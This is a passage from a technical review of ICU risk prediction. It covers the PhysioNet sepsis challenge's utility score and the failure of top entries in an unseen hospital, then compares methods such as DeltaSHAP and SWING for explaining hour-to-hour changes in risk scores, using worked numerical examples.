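If γ(i) is positive, the right prediction is an alarm, and if it is negative, the right prediction is silence. A wrong prediction loses exactly |γ(i)| points compared with the right one. The total is therefore

U_total = Σ (points for the right prediction at i) − Σ |γ(i)| × e(i),

where e(i) is 1 if the model is wrong at i and 0 if it is right. The first sum depends only on the data, so a model can raise its utility only by reducing the second sum, which is the weighted error. The argument works for any score that adds up separate points for each prediction.

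For the example patient, the weights are 0.05 at hour 30, 1 at hour 42, 1.67 at hour 48 and 1.89 at hour 50. A mistake at onset (hour 48) therefore lowers the score 33 times as much as a mistake more than 12 hours earlier.

Hammoud and colleagues trained their model with weighted cross-entropy, a smooth substitute for a count of errors, which is hard to minimize directly because it jumps whenever a prediction flips. The model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, each of which corrects the mistakes of the trees before it. Its input was the last 20 hours of data, with gaps forward-filled and, for each variable, an extra column counting the hours since the last measurement. The team then chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest utility on the training data. The model scored 0.332 on the hidden tests and came sixth.

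Hammoud and colleagues tested the model on public patients they had held out of training, and it raised at least one alarm for 45% of those who never developed sepsis. Among the septic patients it detected, the median first alarm came 27 hours before onset, far earlier than the score is meant to encourage. But the score penalizes such early alarms lightly, since keeping one on from 27 to 12 hours before onset loses about 0.75 points, less than the penalty for one hour without an alarm at onset.

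They also compared the model's risk score at onset with its score 15 hours earlier, for the 407 septic patients whose records went back that far. For 283 of them (70%), the risk was higher at the earlier time, although on average the score rose over the last five hours before onset. Hammoud and colleagues attribute this to the weights, because a model can gain by slightly raising its score near onset even if this greatly raises its scores many hours earlier.

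For most of these patients, an explanation of why this model's score changed over those 15 hours would have to account for a fall in predicted risk as sepsis approached. Such an explanation could be faithful to the model but implausible. The result comes from one model trained for the utility score, so models trained on the plain labels may behave differently.

### The results and the collapse in hospital C

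In the official phase of the challenge, 104 teams submitted 853 entries. The organizers could score 430 of them, from 88 teams. During the competition, teams received scores only for hidden patients from hospital A. Each team then chose one entry, which the organizers ran once on the full hidden data.

The table lists the five best official entries and an unofficial entry that outscored them all but did not meet the competition's requirements. The method descriptions come from the titles in PhysioNet's list of the teams' publications.

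| Entry | Method | All | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | signatures | 0.360 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| Second | boosted trees | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| Third | boosted trees | 0.339 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
| Fourth | time-phased model | 0.337 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 |
| Fifth | patterns of missing values | 0.337 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 |
| Unofficial | boosted trees | 0.364 | 0.430 | 0.422 | −0.048 |

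A signature is a mathematical summary of the path that a set of measurements follows over time. The winning entry scored 0.541 and 0.524 on the public patients from hospitals A and B, whose data it had trained on, and about 0.43 on new patients from the same hospitals.

In hospital C, all six entries scored below zero, so a program that never raised an alarm would have beaten them. This barely affected the final ranking because, judging by the scores in the table, C accounted for about 13% of the points available. A team could therefore win the challenge with a program that, by the challenge's own measure, did more harm than good in a hospital it had not trained on.

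The organizers then checked whether entries with a high AUROC also had a high utility score. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the entries in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was 0.791 in A and 0.839 in B, but only 0.054 in C. They also checked whether each measure put the entries in the same order in different hospitals:

| Rank correlation | A and B | A and C | B and C |
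|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| Utility | 0.949 | −0.033 | 0.013 |

So entries that ranked patient-hours relatively well in A and B also did so in C, but a high utility score in A or B did not help predict the utility score in C.

The most likely explanation is the alarm threshold. Unlike AUROC, utility depends on the risk at which the program raises an alarm. Suppose a model gives every patient in C a risk 20 percentage points higher than it would give a similar patient in A. This doesn't change how the model ranks the hours within C, so its AUROC there stays the same. But many more hours cross the threshold, and nearly all of the extra alarms are false. The teams could set their thresholds only on data from A and B, so they had no way to correct such a shift.

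The correlations fit this account but do not prove it. They compare only the order of the entries, so every model's AUROC could have dropped in C without changing the correlations. The entries also ranged from very weak to strong, which makes high correlations easier to get, and the top few could have changed places without much effect on the correlations.

Reyna and colleagues instead emphasize that traditional measures such as AUROC do not necessarily capture clinical usefulness. They also observe that programs that overfitted the public data typically did worse in hospital system C, particularly if they had learned one hospital's data collection practices. Such practices can distort explanations as well as predictions.

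### Seventy models vote

If the models made different mistakes in hospital C, combining them might cancel out some of those mistakes. Reyna and Clifford tried this with 70 of the 88 final entries. They left out 11 that would not run on the full public data and 7 that did no better than a model that never predicts sepsis when tested on the public patients from at least one hospital.

They first measured how similar the models' predictions were. For each pair of models, they divided the number of hours in which both raised an alarm by the number in which at least one did. The overlap was especially high in C, which they attribute to many models making the same errors. Thresholds that were too low for C could also explain it, because any two models that raise alarms most of the time will overlap heavily.

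To build the voting model, they added entries one at a time, keeping those that most improved its score on the public data, and stopped when the score no longer improved. They could add the same entry more than once, which gave it more votes. In A and B, the voting model raised an alarm if at least half of the votes were for an alarm. In C, it raised one only if all the models but one agreed.

The voting model did modestly better than the individual models in all three hospitals. In hospital C, the improvement came with a rule that makes alarms much rarer, which again suggests that the individual models had been raising too many. Reyna and Clifford say they did not use the utility scores from the test data when they designed the voting model. But they chose the strict rule because they expected the models to do badly in C, and the organizers had already published results showing that the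 models did badly there, so this was not a blind test of whether voting helps in a new hospital.

The gain was small because the best models were alike. Reyna and Clifford regret that the models failed in C in the same way, since voting could have corrected more errors if the failures had differed. The similarity may be partly due to shared software libraries. The organizers also disqualified several teams for prohibited collaboration, after an investigation that began when supposedly separate teams got exactly the same score. They cannot rule out that some collusion went unnoticed.

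Reyna and Clifford also doubt whether hospital C was a fair test. The organizers matched its data to those of A and B one variable at a time, but differences in patients or care could still make the variables relate to each other differently or change differently over time. Perhaps no model could have worked well in C without some training data from there. A few entries scored above zero in C, including one with 0.193 there and 0.156 in A, but Reyna and Clifford consider such models too weak to be useful anywhere. Researchers with only the public files cannot investigate further, because those files contain no patients from C.

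## What the two tasks offer a test of explanations

Both tasks require a risk score for each hour of an ICU stay, so researchers can run the same explanation method on both with little extra work. PhysioNet labels the *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) "Credentialed Access" and the sepsis data from Reyna and colleagues "Open Access".

| | Decompensation | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
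| Event | death | onset of sepsis under the challenge's rule |
| Horizon | 24 hours | 6 hours, and the label stays positive after onset |
| Variables | 17, mostly vital signs and the coma scale | 40, of which 26 are laboratory values |
| Labelled hours | 3.43 million | about 1.5 million in the public files |
| Positive hours | 2.06% | about 2.5% in Kim and colleagues' version, which has a 12-hour horizon |
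| Hospitals | one, in Boston | two in the public files, in Boston and Atlanta |
| Measurement | vital signs about hourly, glucose and pH when ordered | vital signs about hourly, most laboratory values about daily |
| Access | training course and signed agreement | open download |

### What makes them useful

An average patient in either dataset provides dozens of hour-to-hour changes. Comparing a patient with the same patient an hour earlier also allows a simple check that isn't possible in a task with one prediction per patient. Age and sex are the same at 10:00 and 11:00, so they cannot have moved the score on their own, and an explanation that attributes much of a change to them is suspect.

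With a 48-hour window, two adjacent predictions share 47 of their 48 rows. Kim and colleagues use a version of the decompensation task with 42 columns, so each hour 42 new numbers enter the window and 42 old ones leave. The other 1,974 stay but move back by one row. A method that explains a change in the risk score has to divide that change among all of these numbers. Kim and colleagues compare only hours less than 48 apart, because windows further apart share no rows.

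The irregular measurements test whether a method can distinguish a real measurement from a value copied forward from an earlier one. In an invented case from the same paper, the risk rises from 10% to 80% after new measurements, then to 85% an hour later, when every value in the newest row is a forward-filled copy. The final increase of five percentage points is a delayed response to the earlier measurements, but a method that favors recent rows would attribute it to the copies.

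Clinicians also know whether a change in many of the variables should raise or lower the risk, so they can check an explanation against that knowledge. In the cases that Kim and colleagues present, falls in systolic blood pressure and blood pH raised the predicted risk of death and a rise in oxygen saturation lowered it, as a doctor would expect. But this check is weak for heart rate or temperature, where both extremes are dangerous. Oxygen saturation can also rise because staff turned up the oxygen, even if the patient isn't recovering.

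### No answer key

Both datasets contain measurements and outcomes, but neither includes a known correct explanation of which measurements should account for a given change in risk. Researchers can build a known answer into artificial data. In one artificial dataset that Kim and colleagues use, the label turns positive exactly two steps after a spike in one of three series, so a correct explanation points to that spike.

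The MIMIC-III decompensation labels depend only on when a patient died, so they cannot be used to check whether an explanation fits the cause of death. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2019) used a different dataset for that check in *AdaCare*. Their network has internal weights meant to show which measurements matter for each patient. They tested its accuracy on MIMIC-III decompensation, but they examined the weights on records of 656 patients with end-stage kidney disease, whose causes of death they knew. They could then check whether the weight on albumin, a blood protein, was high for patients who died of the infections it is associated with.

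### Same dataset, different task

Ma and colleagues also repeat, in nearly the same words, the 4.2% positive rate that Song and colleagues gave for decompensation. Harutyunyan and colleagues reported 2.06%. All three papers give the same total number of hours, so the 4.2% is most likely a copied error rather than a sign of a different task.

The error still affects how good the results look. Ma and colleagues' AUPRC of 0.304 is about seven times the chance level if the positive rate is 4.2%, and about fifteen times if it is 2.06%.

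One real difference, according to Ma and colleagues, is that the network Song and colleagues described combines each hour's measurements with later ones, which are unavailable in online prediction. When Ma and colleagues rebuilt the network to use only past data, its AUPRC was 0.252, compared with the 0.316 that Song and colleagues had reported for the network trained on this task alone. Some of the gap may come from other differences in training, but the later measurements may also have raised the published score.

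*RAIM* (Xu, Biswal and colleagues, 2018) predicted decompensation for the MIMIC-III patients who have matched recordings from bedside monitors. Its inputs included electrocardiograms with 125 readings per second, laboratory results and treatments. The closeness of its AUROC (0.902) to Ma and colleagues' (0.900) means little because the patients and inputs differ. An explanation of the RAIM model could point to a newly started drug, which is impossible on the standard benchmark.

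Kim and colleagues changed both tasks. Their decompensation data have about 2.5 million windows, of which 63,000 are positive. The benchmark has some 930,000 more hours but only about 8,000 more positives, so their positive rate is higher, at 2.5%. Their summary gives 32 variables, but their full list has 42 columns. The list includes hours elapsed but omits the flags that mark real measurements. A network trained on it can therefore respond to the passage of time, but not directly to the fact that staff ordered a test. The reverse is true of a network trained on the original grid, so faithful explanations of the same patient's score could differ between the two versions.

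Kim and colleagues label an hour positive for sepsis if onset falls within the next 12 hours. For the patient in the previous section, whose sepsis began at hour 48, their positive labels run from hour 36 until onset, whereas the challenge's run from hour 42 to the end of the record. A high score at hour 38 is therefore correct under the 12-hour rule but a false alarm under the challenge's. A model trained under the 12-hour rule is also less likely to learn what established sepsis looks like.

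Such choices also change the results of tests on explanations. Kim and colleagues' main removal score is the total movement in the predicted change as they replace the 50 values that a method ranks highest, multiplied by 1,000. On decompensation with a 48-hour window, the score was 23.87 for SWING, the method they propose, and 13.42 for the older Integrated Gradients. With a 72-hour window, the scores were 13.79 and 8.71. On sepsis with a 48-hour window, SWING scored 3.10. The score also depends on how much the model's output moves, so these drops do not show that the explanations got worse. Ranking methods on the same model and version of the data is therefore more informative than comparing raw scores across versions.

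### How rarely the risk moves

Kim and colleagues also give removal scores separately for steps where the predicted risk changed by at least 0.1 (10 percentage points) from one hour to the next and for steps where it changed by less. They do not report how common the large changes were, but their averages make an estimate possible. If q is the share of steps with a large change, then

S_all = q × S_large + (1 − q) × S_small,

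and therefore

q = (S_all − S_small) / (S_large − S_small).

For SWING, this gives (23.87 − 21.25) / (397.28 − 21.25) = 2.62 / 376.03, or about 0.7%. Results are similar for other methods, including WinIT, which was designed for time series.

| Method | All steps | Large changes | Small changes | Implied share of large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 397.28 | 21.25 | 0.70% |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.42 | 281.32 | 11.44 | 0.73% |
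| WinIT | 19.64 | 341.14 | 17.58 | 0.64% |

This inference assumes that all the averages come from the same set of test steps, which may not be exactly true. Kim and colleagues also replaced the 50 values that each method ranks lowest, and the same arithmetic on those scores gives 0.87% to 1.00%. The two estimates should agree more closely if the set were the same. The safest conclusion is that between one step in 160 and one in 100 had a large change.

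Kim and colleagues list 6,221 patient records for decompensation, with five samples from each, or 31,105 samples in all. About 220 of these samples (0.7%) had a large change. About 88% of SWING's overall score comes from how well the methods explain changes of less than 10 percentage points. Some of these small changes matter, since a rise from 1% to 5% is a fivefold increase in risk. But few would meet a rule like the one Hardt and colleagues suggested, which requires the risk to rise by at least half, to above 20%.

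Comparing hours further apart would give more change in risk to explain. When Kim and colleagues compared predictions six hours apart, the removal score for Integrated Gradients rose from 13.42 to 44.17, which suggests that the risk had changed more.

The task also makes large changes rare. A model that matched the decompensation labels perfectly would make at most one large change per death, or roughly one per thousand steps in the benchmark's test set. Kim and colleagues' network made large changes several times as often. Some of these may be part of a gradual climb before a death, with several large steps in a row, and others may be unrelated to the patient's condition.

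### When the change is noise

Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, measured how much risk scores fluctuate over short periods. They froze each trained model, added or removed the latest measurements and recorded the score each time. Their stability score is

L = average of |f(t) − f(t′)| / |t − t′|

over pairs of times up to 10 minutes apart, where f(t) is the predicted risk at time t. They chose 10 minutes with clinicians, as a period over which abrupt swings in risk would be implausible. A lower L means a steadier score. They also counted how often the risk crossed 0.5, since each crossing would turn an alarm on or off.

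They used records from emergency departments, ICUs and general hospital care, but did not use either of the two tasks here. One of their tasks is also called decompensation, but it means a new fast heart rate, low blood pressure or low oxygen level within 90 minutes, and 13.2% of cases are positive. On that task, two small sequence models, GPT-2 and Mamba, had almost the same AUROC (0.698 and 0.696), but Mamba's score fluctuated more than four times as much, with an L of 0.080 compared with 0.018 for GPT-2. In predicting death in hospital, the language model Qwen3-32B was the most accurate of the six models and also the least stable.

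A low L is not always good. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that L doesn't allow for real changes in the patient, so it penalizes a model that reacts correctly to a sudden collapse. One version of GPT-2 had an L of 0.0000 when predicting dangerously high potassium and still ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.784. Its risk scores barely changed over time, so an explanation would have almost no changes to account for.

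These results concern changes over minutes and come from other datasets, so they cannot show how much of the hourly movement in the two tasks is noise. They do show that two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how much their scores move, and each movement has its own faithful explanation. Suppose a patient's temperature rises from 37.0°C to 37.2°C, the risk jumps from 22% to 34%, and an hour later both return to where they were. An explanation that credits all 12 points to temperature may be exactly right about the model, and it would do well in a removal test because restoring the old temperature removes the jump. It would still give a doctor no information about the patient, although a developer could learn from it that the model is too sensitive.

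Both tasks keep producing scores after each change, so researchers could at least check whether the risk stays at its new level over the next few hours. A lasting change could still be a mistake, but one that disappears without any treatment or new finding is more likely to be noise.

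## How a change in risk is divided among measurements

Some early decompensation models came with built-in explanations. They used attention, and researchers read a large attention weight as a sign that an input mattered. The RAIM network of Xu and colleagues computes a weight α for each time step and a weight β for each channel (each separate signal from the monitors). The weight on channel k at time step j is

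A(k, j) = β(k) × α(j).

The time weights are positive and add up to 1, and so do the channel weights. Because each entry is a time weight multiplied by a channel weight, the ratio between two channels' weights is the same at every time step in the window. RAIM's weights therefore cannot show that heart rate mattered more at 10:00 and oxygen saturation more at 14:00. One version also limits the time weights to steps near a new laboratory test or the start of a treatment, so staff decisions determine which moments can appear in the explanation.

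AdaCare, the network of Ma and colleagues, uses a relative of attention. For each record r it computes

u = σ(U × ReLU(V × r)),

where U and V are tables of learned numbers, ReLU replaces negative values with 0, and σ squeezes each result to between 0 and 1. AdaCare multiplies each measurement by its own entry in u before passing it on. It does the same for patterns that it extracts over shorter and longer stretches of the record. These weights need not add up to 1, so many can be high at once.

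Neither kind of weight can explain a change in risk. The weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a measurement raised or lowered the score. RAIM's time weights add up to 1 at both 10:00 and 11:00, so the changes in the weights add up to 0 even if the risk rose by 40 percentage points. An input with a high weight may also have no effect on the score, because later layers of the network may not use it.

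### Withholding a measurement

Another approach is to withhold a measurement from a trained model and see how its prediction changes. Tonekaboni and colleagues did this for online prediction in 2020 with the FIT method, and Leung and colleagues extended it in 2021 with WinIT.

As Kim and colleagues summarize it in *DeltaSHAP*, FIT scores a measurement by its contribution to the shift between the previous prediction and the current one. It compares the current prediction with what the model would predict if that measurement were missing. A second model, trained to generate realistic patient data, supplies plausible values in its place. FIT expresses the gap between two predictions as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an event with probability p in one prediction and q in the other, this is

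KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The result is 0 if the predictions agree and positive if they don't. With p = 0.5, it is 0.087 whether q is 0.3 or 0.7, so it doesn't show whether the risk rose or fell.

FIT can also miss a delayed effect. Suppose a lactate result arrives at 10:00 but the predicted risk rises only at 12:00. The shift at 10:00 is small, so FIT would give the result little importance. WinIT adds up a measurement's effects on the predictions of several later hours, which would include the rise at 12:00. It still gives only the size of the effect, and like FIT it needs a generative model, which makes it slow. Both methods also score each measurement for the whole series rather than for the change between two chosen hours.

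### Turning the change into a single output

A simple way to explain a change would be to explain the score at each of the two hours and subtract the earlier explanation from the later one. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) examined hour-by-hour explanations around episodes of circulatory failure. It found that the explanation at one time step does not retain the contributions from earlier steps, which makes it hard to trace how a problem developed. Methods that blank out values could also mix in measurements taken after the time of the prediction.

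Subtraction has a more basic problem. For many methods, the difference between two explanations is not an explanation of the difference. *Delta-XAI*, which Kim and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, avoids this with a wrapper, a function g that contains the original model f:

g(X(T1−W+1), …, X(T2)) = f(X(T2−W+1), …, X(T2)) − f(X(T1−W+1), …, X(T1)).

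The function g takes every hour in either window as input and outputs the change in the score from T1 to T2. If T1 and T2 are one hour apart and each window covers 48 hours, the input has 49 rows. Any method that can explain a single output can therefore explain the change without retraining the model. Of the fourteen methods that Kim and colleagues adapted, ten worked on g unchanged, and four, including FIT, needed small alterations.

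By default, Kim and colleagues explain the outcome whose probability rose the most. In the decompensation task, that is death when the risk rises and survival when it falls. When the risk falls, a positive attribution therefore marks a measurement that lowered the risk of death. The examples below explain the risk itself, even when it falls.

### New, retained and dropped hours

For some methods subtraction is valid after all. A method is linear if its explanation of f − h is always its explanation of f minus its explanation of h. Integrated Gradients, published in 2017, is linear, and it also has completeness. It moves the input gradually from a baseline b to the real values x and tracks how steeply the output responds to each value along the way:

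a(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) dα, with the slope taken at b + α(x − b).

The usual baseline is all zeros. If the model is a weighted sum, the slope is the weight, so each value's attribution is its weight times its difference from the baseline.

For any linear and complete method with a fixed baseline, Kim and colleagues prove that the prediction change splits into three parts. Let a1(t) be the total attribution to hour t in the explanation of the earlier score, and a2(t) the same for the later score. Then

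change = Σ a2(t) over new hours + Σ [a2(t) − a1(t)] over retained hours − Σ a1(t) over dropped hours.

In an invented example, a model with one variable and a three-hour window calculates its score by multiplying the readings by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, from oldest to newest, and adding the results. Three readings of 0.5 give a score of 0.35. In hour 4, a reading of 1 arrives and the oldest reading drops out of the window, so the score rises to 0.55.

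| Hour | Reading | Attribution at hour 3 | Attribution at hour 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dropped) | 0.5 | 0.05 | | −0.05 |
| 2 (retained) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 3 (retained) | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4 (new) | 1 | | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| **Total** | | **0.35** | **0.55** | **+0.20** |

The new hour contributes +0.40, the retained hours −0.15 and the dropped hour −0.05. The retained readings lose influence because they have moved to positions with smaller weights. Kim and colleagues call the −0.15 the "delayed effect" of the retained measurements, although no effect is delayed in this example.

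Now suppose nobody takes a reading in hour 4, and forward-filling supplies another 0.5. The window still contains the same three numbers, so the score stays at 0.35 and the change is zero. The split still attributes +0.20 to the filled-in value, offset by −0.15 for the retained hours and −0.05 for the dropped one.

The arithmetic is correct, but the baseline is unhelpful because the +0.20 compares the filled value with a reading of zero, which the patient never had. Adding up each variable's attributions across all hours removes the problem here, because the only variable's total is 0, but this can fail when variables interact. For example, suppose a score is age times lactate, on scales where the patient's age is 1 and lactate rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline splits the product equally between its two factors, so it attributes half of the 0.2 rise to age,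 which did not change.

### DeltaSHAP compares the hour with and without its new data

DeltaSHAP takes the patient's own last values as the reference. Kim and colleagues define the change as

Δ = f(window) − f(window without the newest hour's measurements),

with forward-filling in place of the missing measurements. DeltaSHAP then divides Δ among the newly observed variables by means of Shapley values, a 1953 idea from game theory for sharing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the change in the score when the model receives only the new measurements in the set S. The share of measurement j is

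φ(j) = average over all orders of [v(S with j added) − v(S)],

where S contains the measurements that come before j in the order.

Suppose the risk is 10% without the new results, 20% with only the new lactate, 15% with only the new blood pressure and 40% with both. Lactate adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 17.5. Blood pressure adds 5 or 20, so its share is 12.5. The two shares add up to the 30-point rise, and each includes half of the extra rise that occurs only when both results are present.

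Calculating the shares exactly requires the model's output for every combination of new measurements, so Kim and colleagues average over 25 random orders instead. The exact calculation would often be feasible, because an average hour in the public sepsis data has about seven measurements, which make only 128 combinations. Apart from rounding, the shares already add up to Δ, because each order starts with no new measurements and ends with all of them. The method's final step, which rescales the shares to add up to Δ, therefore only corrects rounding.

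In the worked example, DeltaSHAP attributes +0.20 to the real reading of 1. When hour 4 has only a forward-filled value, there is no change to divide, so that value receives nothing. A variable that stays constant, such as age, also receives nothing. A new test result that repeats the last one receives nothing either, unless the model's inputs also include a flag for new measurements.

DeltaSHAP's weakness is its definition of Δ, which Kim and colleagues describe as the difference between consecutive predictions, although both terms in the formula use the current window. This makes no difference in the worked example because the earlier readings were all equal. If the readings were instead 0.5, 0.5, a measured 1 in hour 3 and a forward-filled 1 in hour 4, the score would rise from 0.55 to 0.65 in hour 4 as the readings moved back through the window. Hour 4 has no new measurement, so Δ would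 be 0 and DeltaSHAP would leave the rise unexplained. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss delayed effects of earlier observations.

### SWING follows the patient's past windows

SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients) explains the actual difference between the two scores. It adapts Integrated Gradients in two ways. Its baselines are windows from the patient's own recent past instead of zeros, and its paths pass through any windows in between. Kim and colleagues chose such paths because a model may behave erratically on the unrealistic inputs that lie between a row of zeros and a real patient. For a general path γ, the attribution is

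a(i) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x(i) at γ(α)) × (dγ(i)/dα) dα.

This is the slope at each point on the path, multiplied by how fast the value is moving there. Write a(P → Q) for the attributions along the path from the window ending at hour P to the window ending at hour Q. Then

SWING = ½ × [a(T1−1 → T2) + a(T2−1 → T2) − a(T1−1 → T1) − a(T2−1 → T1)].

Without the averaging, the attributions can add up to the wrong total. If each window's only baseline were the window an hour earlier, they would add up to the latest hour's change in risk minus the previous hour's change. For a risk that climbs from 10% to 20% to 30%, that total is zero. With all four paths, the extra terms cancel and the total is the true change of 10 percentage points.

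The subtraction also has to match attributions by clock time. Row 2 of one window is row 1 of the next, so subtracting row from row would mix different hours. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026), which applies SWING to sensor readings from data centers, explicitly includes a step that places each window's attributions at the correct clock times before subtracting. Its paths start five steps before each window, whereas those of Kim and colleagues start one step before by default, so the two versions can give different explanations of the same model.

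If the reading before hour 1 was also 0.5, SWING gives sensible answers to both versions of the worked example. It attributes +0.20 to a real reading of 1 and zero to a forward-filled 0.5, with nothing for the other hours. It also attributes nothing to a variable that stays constant throughout, because such a variable never moves along the paths. The case with a real 1 in hour 3 and a copy of it in hour 4 turns out differently. The attribution to the copy is

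½ × 0.4 × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = +0.10,

and the attribution to the real measurement in hour 3 is

½ × 0.2 × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] − ½ × 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.

SWING attributes the whole rise to an unmeasured value and none to the measurement that caused the rise. The table compares the attributions to hour 4 in the three cases.

| Hour 4 | Change in score | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | DeltaSHAP | SWING |
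|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reading of 1 after steady 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Forward-filled 0.5 after steady 0.5 | 0 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward-filled 1 after a real 1 in hour 3 | +0.10 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.10 |

Kim and colleagues motivated their approach partly with a case like the last one, in which the risk rises slightly while every new value is a copy. They argued that explaining changes would highlight real observations and play down filled ones. The example shows that SWING doesn't guarantee this, even with a very simple model. Its attribution does reflect the model's behavior, because the score would be lower if the hour 4 value had returned to 0.5, but a doctor looking in the record for a new result at hour 4 would find none.

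One fix would be to add each copy's attribution to the measurement it was copied from, which here would move the +0.10 to hour 3. Another would be to use a single straight path from the old window to the new one. For adjacent hours, such a path gives zero to a newest value that repeats the previous hour's, for any model, and here it attributes the +0.10 to hour 3. Kim and colleagues tested a similar method, with paths that start from the two windows being compared. It did worse than SWING in removal tests on predictions 24 hours apart, but those tests do not check whether the attribution goes to real measurements.

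### Three guarantees

Kim and colleagues prove that SWING has three properties: completeness, implementation invariance and skew-symmetry.

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in the score. It rules out an explanation that accounts for only 5 of 20 percentage points, but it restricts only the total. In the forward-filled version of the worked example, +0.20, −0.15 and −0.05 add up correctly to a change of zero, and so would +20, −15 and −5. SWING samples a limited number of points along each path, so for a neural network the total is only approximately right. Rajkumar and colleagues checked this total in their own version and treated faithfulness as a separate question.

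An attribution method with implementation invariance gives the same attributions to any two networks that produce the same output for every possible input, however different they are inside. This includes inputs that can't occur in correctly recorded data. For example, a model that uses the total coma score can agree with one that uses its three parts on every correctly recorded patient. The two would still disagree if the total were 15 and the parts added up to 9, so the guarantee doesn't apply and their explanations can differ.

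Skew-symmetry means that swapping the two times reverses the sign of every contribution. If lactate contributes +30 percentage points to a rise between 10:00 and 11:00, it contributes −30 when the comparison runs from 11:00 back to 10:00. This holds only if both explanations are for the same outcome. With the default described earlier, swapping the times would also switch the explained outcome from death to survival, so the signs would stay the same.

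All three properties concern how the attributions relate to the model, not to the patient. An explanation that attributes a rise in risk to norepinephrine, a drug given to patients in shock, can satisfy all three and still mislead anyone who concludes that the drug did harm. In *DynSurvX*, a paper on explaining survival predictions, Nguyen and Guilloux (2026) likewise note that if a model has learned inaccurate associations, a faithful explanation can only reflect them. They therefore check a model's accuracy before interpreting its explanations. This precaution is sensible, but it would not catch the norepinephrine problem, because the drug's association with death is real and helps the model predict.

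### What a measurement shows and when it was taken

In the worked example, the 0.5 from hour 3 contributes 0.20 to the score while it is the newest reading and 0.10 an hour later. Only its position has changed. An ordinary attribution combines the effects of value and position in one number.

*OrdShap* (2025) separates the effect of an entry's value from the effect of its position by changing the order of entries in a patient's record while keeping their values. In one example, which predicts whether a hospital stay will last at least three days, a positive position score means that the predicted probability rises when an entry comes later in the sequence. Shuffling can create impossible histories, such as a recovery before the illness, so part of a position score may come from the model's behavior on unrealistic inputs.

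Also in 2025, *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction* applied this idea to sepsis and called it Positional Explanation. The method splits each attribution into a part for the measurement's content and a part for its position. The models were GPT-2 and Mamba, fine-tuned on sepsis data from PhysioNet and on MC-MED, a collection of emergency-department records. *Interpreting Sepsis Prediction through Positional Explanation* (2026), apparently its successor, calls the two parts "what" and "when" scores and adds MedGemma, a medical language model.

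Both sepsis papers aim to explain why a model flags a patient, whereas *Delta-XAI* explains why the score moved. Separating the effect of a reading's content from the effect of its position could still help explain changes. When the forward-filled 0.5 left the score at 0.35, every reading was 0.5, so the nonzero attributions came only from readings entering the window, moving back through it or leaving it. Separate attributions could show that the content contributed nothing. A position effect can still be ambiguous. A model may give a recent lactate more weight because it describes the patient's current state, or only because the network tends to favor recent rows, and the score alone doesn't show which.

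### Shapley values for survival curves

Dynamic survival models predict a patient's chance of surviving to each of many future times, and they update this survival curve as data arrive. The decompensation score is 1 minus the chance of surviving the next 24 hours, so it corresponds to one point on the curve. Two methods from 2026 explain these models. Neither was developed on the two intensive-care tasks, and both papers use records of patients with a chronic liver disease.

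*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) divides the patient's history into time intervals and treats each variable in each interval as a player in the Shapley game. It calculates separate attributions for each future time on the survival curve, so a measurement could matter a lot for survival to next month and little for survival to next year.

Their main concern is what to put in place of a withheld measurement. The common choice, marginal replacement, takes values from other patients and ignores how they fit with the rest of the record. A patient whose albumin has been falling for months may suddenly receive a normal value from someone else. Anokhina and colleagues warn that such jumps can make the model's output unreliable and push too much credit onto the latest time point. Their alternative, conditional replacement, predicts each withheld value from the previous interval:

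x(t) = w × x(t−1) + b + random noise,

where x(t−1) contains all the variables in the previous interval, and w and b come from other patients' records. On the liver data, marginal replacement gave almost all the credit in one model to the last visit, while conditional replacement gave more to earlier visits. Nobody knows the correct division for those patients, so the difference alone does not show which method is better.

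Conditional replacement also has a drawback, because it can give credit to a measurement that the model ignores. If a model uses mean blood pressure but not systolic pressure, systolic pressure can still receive credit because it helps predict the mean. Marginal replacement would give it none. DeltaSHAP uses a third method, forward-filling, which substitutes the patient's own last value. This avoids using another patient's data but assumes that nothing would have changed.

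The other obstacle is the number of players, since a 48-hour window with 42 variables has 2,016 pairs of hour and variable. Nguyen and Guilloux reduce the work by calculating in two phases. They first treat each variable's whole history as one player and keep only the variables whose share of the total importance exceeds a threshold. They then divide the remaining histories into intervals and continue subdividing any interval that still matters. If five of the 42 variables pass the first phase and each ends up with eight intervals, the second phase has only 40 players.

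The shortcut can miss important measurements when a patient's condition reverses. If early heart rates raise the score by 10 percentage points and later ones lower it by 10, the heart-rate history as a whole may have an importance near zero. The first phase would then discard heart rate, even though it accounts for both the deterioration and the recovery.

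## What removal tests and tests with known answers found

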